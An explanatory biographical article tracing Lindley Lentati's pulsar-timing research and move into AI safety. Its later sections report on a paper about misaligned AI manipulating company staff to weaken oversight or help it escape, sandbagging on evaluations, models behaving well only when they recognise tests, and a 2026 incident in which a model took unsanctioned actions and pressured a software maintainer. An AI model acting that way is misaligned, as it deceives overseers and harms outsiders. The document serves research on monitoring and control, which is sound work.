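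The team added two kinds of slow noise to the usual models. System noise affects only one combination of telescope, receiver and recorder. Band noise affects one range of radio frequencies at every telescope. To find system noise, the team gave the program a parameter that selected which system the noise applied to. They accepted an additional noise component only if it raised the log evidence by at least 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1.

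In PSR J1730−2304, noise from a telescope system looked like spin noise from the pulsar. In the European data alone, adding spin noise to the model raised the log evidence by 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. However, more than 90% of the statistical weight came from one system at the Nançay telescope in France. When the team allowed for noise in that system, they could not distinguish it from spin noise using the European data. Data from the Parkes telescope on the same pulsar did not show the same noise. With both data sets, a model with system noise had a log evidence 6 higher than one with spin noise, and the apparent spin noise disappeared.

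Ten pulsars had system noise, eight of them in the Nançay data at 1,400 megahertz. In three of the eight, the noise showed bumps or troughs between mid-2007 and early 2008, when the telescope had known errors in its polarisation calibration. The model spread the noise evenly over all years, which describes a temporary fault poorly. In a test on PSR J1730−2304, restricting the noise to the period after the fault began improved the log evidence by about 3.

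Band noise appeared in four pulsars, and its origin was less clear. In PSR J1643−1224, Parkes and NANOGrav recorded the same slow variations at low frequencies, so an instrument was probably not the cause. The variations grew more steeply towards low frequencies than a change in the dispersion measure would cause. The team attributed them to interstellar gas that scattered or bent the radio waves by varying amounts. For PSR J1600−3053, they estimated from high-frequency data that scattering should delay low-frequency pulses by about 10 microseconds, and the observed fluctuations were 5 to 10 microseconds. In PSR J0437−4715, interference or calibration errors remained possible, because no second telescope had observed it at the same frequencies.

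One receiver observes many pulsars, so its faults could produce similar red noise in all of them and mimic a background. Unrecognised noise can also hide a background by making a good pulsar look unstable. For PSR J0437−4715, a model with only spin noise and dispersion changes gave a limit of $1.3\times10^{-14}$. Adding system and band noise lowered the limit by more than a third, to $8.2\times10^{-15}$.

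Lentati and colleagues tested whether adding unnecessary noise terms would by itself lower the limit. In simulated data that contained only white noise and dispersion changes, the extra terms left the limit unchanged. But the simulation contained no gravitational waves, so it could not show whether the extra terms would absorb a real signal. That was a risk in the actual data, where band noise at the highest frequencies was indistinguishable from spin noise, which can itself look like a gravitational-wave background.

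### From limits to evidence

In 2020, NANOGrav reported red noise with a common spectrum across its pulsars but could not confirm the Hellings–Downs correlation. The Parkes, European and international arrays soon found similar signals. *Common-red-signal analysis with 24-yr high-precision timing of the European Pulsar Timing Array* (2021) presents the European result.

Evidence for the correlation followed in June 2023, when four groups announced results together. Koberlein (2026) recounts in *Pulsar Timing Arrays Could Look for Evidence of Dark Matter Stars* that NANOGrav had timed 67 pulsars over 15 years. Those pulsars form 2,211 pairs, compared with 15 in the 2015 European analysis. Antoniadis, Arumugam and colleagues (2023), in *The second data release from the European Pulsar Timing Array*, searched 25 pulsars, partly in combination with Indian data. The other two results came from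 the Parkes and Chinese arrays.

The MeerKAT array in South Africa later reported evidence from 83 pulsars observed for 4.5 years, though the strength of that evidence depended heavily on the noise model. A reanalysis with noise models tailored to each pulsar lowered NANOGrav's measured amplitude from $2.4\times10^{-15}$ to $2.1\times10^{-15}$. An apparent excess at 16 nanohertz also faded, partly because of better modelling of sudden changes in PSR J1713+0747. The 2016 study had already found such an event in this pulsar's dispersion measure, and including it in the model raised the log evidence by 35.

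The table compares these amplitudes with the European limits. All values assume the slope expected for black hole pairs.

| Result | $A$, in units of $10^{-15}$ |
|---|---|
| European limit, 2011 | below 6 |
| European limit, 2015 | below 3.0 |
| Same data, pulsar noise held fixed | below 1.7 |
| Common signal in the second international release | 3.9 ± 1.0 |
| NANOGrav, 2023 | 2.4 |
| NANOGrav, tailored noise models | 2.1 |

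The 2015 limit agrees with both NANOGrav values, which are 20% and 30% below it. The limit calculated with fixed pulsar noise would have wrongly excluded them. The signal in the second international release is higher, but its 95% range of 2.9 to 4.9 just overlaps the limit. That release did not provide strong evidence for the Hellings–Downs correlation, and noise from individual pulsars may have contributed to the signal.

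Other limits from those years were too strict. Parkes and NANOGrav results had seemed to rule out amplitudes above about $10^{-15}$. Mingarelli and colleagues attribute this largely to noise models that absorbed part of the background. They cite a 2020 study by Hazboun and colleagues, which found that a NANOGrav limit shifted by about a factor of two depending on the noise model. One cause was a uniform prior on the strength of each pulsar's red noise, which makes strong noise more plausible from the start. The 2015 European analysis also used uniform priors, so its limit may have been somewhat too low.

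The limit of $1\times10^{-15}$ that Lentati and Shannon derived from PSR J1909−3744 in 2015 is harder to reconcile with NANOGrav's measurement, since it is less than half the measured amplitude. The noise model may again be the cause. Chance could also contribute, because a single pulsar gives only one sample of a random background.

The arrays are now pooling their data for a third international release. *Combining Pulsar Timing data with MetaPulsar. The linearized timing model* (2026) cites a 2025 search that already used data from five arrays. The Indian array published its own search, *The Indian Pulsar Timing Array Data Release 2*, in August 2026. Black hole pairs remain the leading explanation for the background, but cosmic strings and other processes in the early universe are still possible sources. Nobody has yet detected an individual pair through its gravitational waves. NANOGrav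 searched for waves from 114 candidate galaxies, and the two candidates it followed up in detail were consistent with noise.

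## The move to machine learning and AI safety

There are few records of Lentati's move out of astrophysics. After the 2019 pulsar data release, the next dated record of their career is the registration of a company in June 2023, and no public record shows where they worked in between.

### Hobson and the first Cambridge Machines

Michael Hobson, who co-wrote TempoNest, had already applied Bayesian statistics to finance. eFinancialCareers' *Meet the tiny quant firm hiring ex-bankers, hedge fund managers and... astrophysicists* (2017) reported that Hobson was working with Quant Insight, a 16-person start-up that two former hedge fund managers had founded in 2014. One of them, Mahmood Noorani, estimated that 20 to 30 factors influence the price of a security, too many for older methods such as multiple regression. The article names no astrophysicist other than Hobson.

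Both founders also became directors of a second company, one of several with "Cambridge Machines" in their names. According to Endole's company data page, *Cambridge Machines Deep Learning And Bayesian Systems Limited*, it existed from April 2017 to January 2026 and had £721 in assets at the end of 2023. Companies House, the British company register, lists five officers, including Hobson, who was a director from January 2018 to January 2020. Lentati is not among them. Employees are not listed, so Lentati could have been one, but there is no evidence of this.

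### Cambridge Inference

Lentati helped to run Cambridge Inference Ltd, which dates from 14 June 2023. According to Companies House, it was called Cambridge Machines Solutions Ltd until 12 January 2024. The original name resembles that of Hobson's earlier company, but only Hobson has been a director of both.

Endole's *Cambridge Inference Ltd* lists Hobson as chief executive officer, Luke Butcher as chief scientific officer and Lentati as chief technical officer. A fourth director, a banker, joined in June 2024. Only Endole gives the job titles, but CorpSignals' *Cambridge Inference Ltd* lists official filings of 28 May 2026 that name Lentati as a director and a "person with significant control", which usually means someone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes.

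The public record does not describe the company's products or customers. Its official category, "other business support service activities", is very broad, and Endole lists no website. In early 2025 the company had three employees. Its cash had fallen from about £690,000 to £262,000 in eight months, and its debts exceeded its assets by £491,000. It issued new shares in July 2025, the month Lentati's first known paper on AI appeared.

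That paper lists Cambridge Inference as one of Lentati's affiliations, which is the main reason to think that the astrophysicist and the AI author are the same person. The company's chief executive, Michael Hobson, is the astrophysicist's long-standing co-author. According to the university profile *Michael Hobson*, he is also a Fellow of Trinity Hall, where Lentati held a research fellowship. The name Lindley Lentati is also very rare, so all these details are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

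### The 2025 paper on manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* has six authors. Dassanayake, Demetroudi, Walpole and Lentati are joint first authors, listed in random order. The senior authors, Jason Brown and Edward Young, conceived and guided the project.

Lentati's other affiliation on the paper is Meridian Impact, the parent organisation of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. In a 2025 job advertisement, the hub described itself as a small organisation that builds a community of researchers and helps people move into AI safety work. Its mentoring programme, MARS, supported the research. MARS pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers, and Lentati was probably one of the newcomers, since the division of labour on the paper fits that pattern.

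The paper is about AI systems that a company uses internally, for example to write code or analyse experiments. Earlier research on controlling such systems had concentrated on the risk that a misaligned system would sabotage code. The six authors argue that it might also manipulate the company's employees into weakening oversight. They therefore want developers to address manipulation explicitly in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a deployment keeps risk acceptably low.

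They argue that a misaligned AI system is likely to attempt manipulation, because people are often the weakest part of a security system and AI is becoming better at influencing them. Such attempts are likely to succeed if nobody has prepared for them, partly because persuasion can look like ordinary help. They add that the consequences could be severe, since an employee with the right access could help an AI system escape its developer's control.

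The second step has the most experimental support. The six authors cite Salvi and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 outperformed humans in 64% of structured debates when it had basic information about its opponents. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months.

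However, these experiments measured persuasion, which is not always manipulation. Using facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, for example, is close to the opposite. The participants were members of the public, who had no reason to be on their guard. The six authors acknowledged that the models of the time could not yet manipulate people in sophisticated ways in the real world, and based their warning on the trend. The experiments make the second step plausible but do not show how often a trained employee would give in.

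### Three arguments for safety

In the paper's main example, a developer claims that a model will not copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of the company. The claim includes a limit on the risk, such as a probability of at most one in a million per year. The developer then splits the claim into smaller ones, one about hacking and another about manipulation, and supports each with evidence. Without the claim about manipulation, the safety case could look complete but omit one way the same outcome could happen.

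To support the claim about manipulation, the six authors adapt three lines of argument that Clymer and colleagues had set out in 2024.

An inability argument holds that the model could not manipulate employees successfully even if it tried. The direct way to support it is to test the model on people. As an example of a passing mark, the six authors suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. That is a demanding standard. If every trial is independent and the model never succeeds, the number of trials $n$ has to satisfy

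$$0.999^n \leq 0.01,$$

which requires about 4,600 trials per task. Even a model that passes could be dangerous if it had many opportunities. At a success rate of exactly 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

Developers can also argue indirectly, by showing that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. The six authors list three such abilities: awareness of its own situation, long-term planning, and an understanding of what other people believe and want. They consider this argument weaker than direct testing, because the list might be incomplete and strength in one ability might make up for weakness in another.

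Both versions fail if the model deliberately performs badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Tice and colleagues (2024) looked for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's parameters. Noise should gradually make a model that is not sandbagging perform worse, but it can make a sandbagging model perform better by disrupting the behaviour that hides its ability. The six authors do not regard this or any other existing check as fully reliable.

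In a control argument, the company accepts that its model might be able and willing to manipulate people, but argues that its safeguards would prevent serious harm. This evidence also comes from tests, in which specialists play the part of the misaligned system. The results are useful only if the tests are at least as hard on the safeguards as real life would be, so the simulated attacker must be at least as capable as the real model, and the people in the test must be at least as easy to influence as the most susceptible employee. The last condition is especially hard to establish, because the company would have to know at least how susceptible that employee could be.

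The six authors expect both arguments to fail eventually. A sufficiently capable model will pass tests of whether it can manipulate people, and once it is as skilled as human experts, specialists can no longer be sure that their simulated attacks are as good as the model's real ones. Developers would then need a trustworthiness argument to show that the model reliably would not manipulate people, even though it could.

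The six authors admit that the evidence for this third argument is insufficient for highly capable models. Developers can put a model in a simulated situation where it would gain from manipulation, or keep records showing that manipulation became rarer during training. But a model that recognises a test or a training exercise may behave well only for that reason, and some models could already recognise tests in 2025. For now, the authors would use such evidence only to support the other two arguments. Their framework is therefore most useful for systems of limited ability and leaves open how to assess highly capable ones.

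### Later evidence

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its authors noted that nobody had yet tested a model that manipulates people in pursuit of a misaligned goal. The largest related experiment since then is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It cites the 2025 paper as an example of growing interest in the subject, but was not designed to test the earlier paper's framework.

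Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third of them then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to the model, which had secret instructions to move them towards one side. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other half. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

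In the policy experiments, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to do so and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Some tactics were associated with more change in people's beliefs and others with less. In the finance and health experiments, the instructions to manipulate affected at least one measure of belief. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

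This supports treating ability and trustworthiness as separate questions, as the 2025 paper does. It also means that if training records show a model manipulating people less often after training, a developer cannot conclude that its remaining attempts would be less effective.

The study also shows how hard it would be to meet the standards that the six authors set. Even if all 10,101 participants had talked to the model, they would have been enough for only two tasks at 4,600 trials each. The model had more influence on financial choices than on health choices, and participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A control test on one group may therefore reveal little about another, such as the staff of an AI company.

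The six authors had argued that larger models are more persuasive and that personal information could make them more so. Other research that Akbulut and colleagues review weakens part of their case. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that model size and personal information both mattered less than the number of relevant facts in a model's answers. But Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, so the value of personal information is still in dispute.

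An incident in 2026 is evidence that a model can try to manipulate people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a hacking exercise with some of its safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes an attempt by the model to pressure the maintainer of a software project. The incident only partly supports a scenario about a developer's own staff, because the maintainer was an outsider and the model was pursuing a task that its testers had set.

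Developers and evaluators have begun to assess internal use of AI more systematically. In February and March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, dated August 2026, uses arguments much like the three in the 2025 paper. It claims that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The resemblance does not show that Lentati and the other authors influenced Anthropic, since the three arguments were already in circulation.

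Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's report.

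Their reasoning resembles an inability argument, although it concerns misalignment in general rather than manipulation. If the six authors are right about how such arguments fail, the judgement will hold only until models become more capable. It also suggests that the lack of good evidence that a capable model is trustworthy, which they described in 2025, persisted in October 2026.

### Mentoring in 2026

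By 2026, Lentati was a mentor in the programme that supported the 2025 paper. *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Invitation to apply* (2026), an April notice from Purdue University to computer science students, lists Lentati, of Cambridge Inference, for one of more than 20 projects. Participants were to start with a week in Britain in July and continue remotely until September.

The project was about "white-box jailbreak monitoring", or examining a model's internal activity for signs that a user is trying to get around its safety training. The plan was to generate jailbreak attempts automatically, combine signals from several layers of the model, and check for an attack continuously as the model processes each small piece of text. The notice also emphasised that the results should be reproducible.

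Some evidence suggests that the approach can work. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of eight language models, describes consistent differences between the models' internal activity on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts, and uses a small classifier to tell them apart. Familiar attacks are easier to recognise than new ones, though, which is a good reason to generate new attempts for testing.

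In this project, a person tries to manipulate the model, which reverses the threat in the 2025 paper. In the paper's terms, a monitor of this kind would support a control argument, because it adds a safeguard that does not depend on the model's good behaviour. As of early December 2026, Lentati had published no results from the project.
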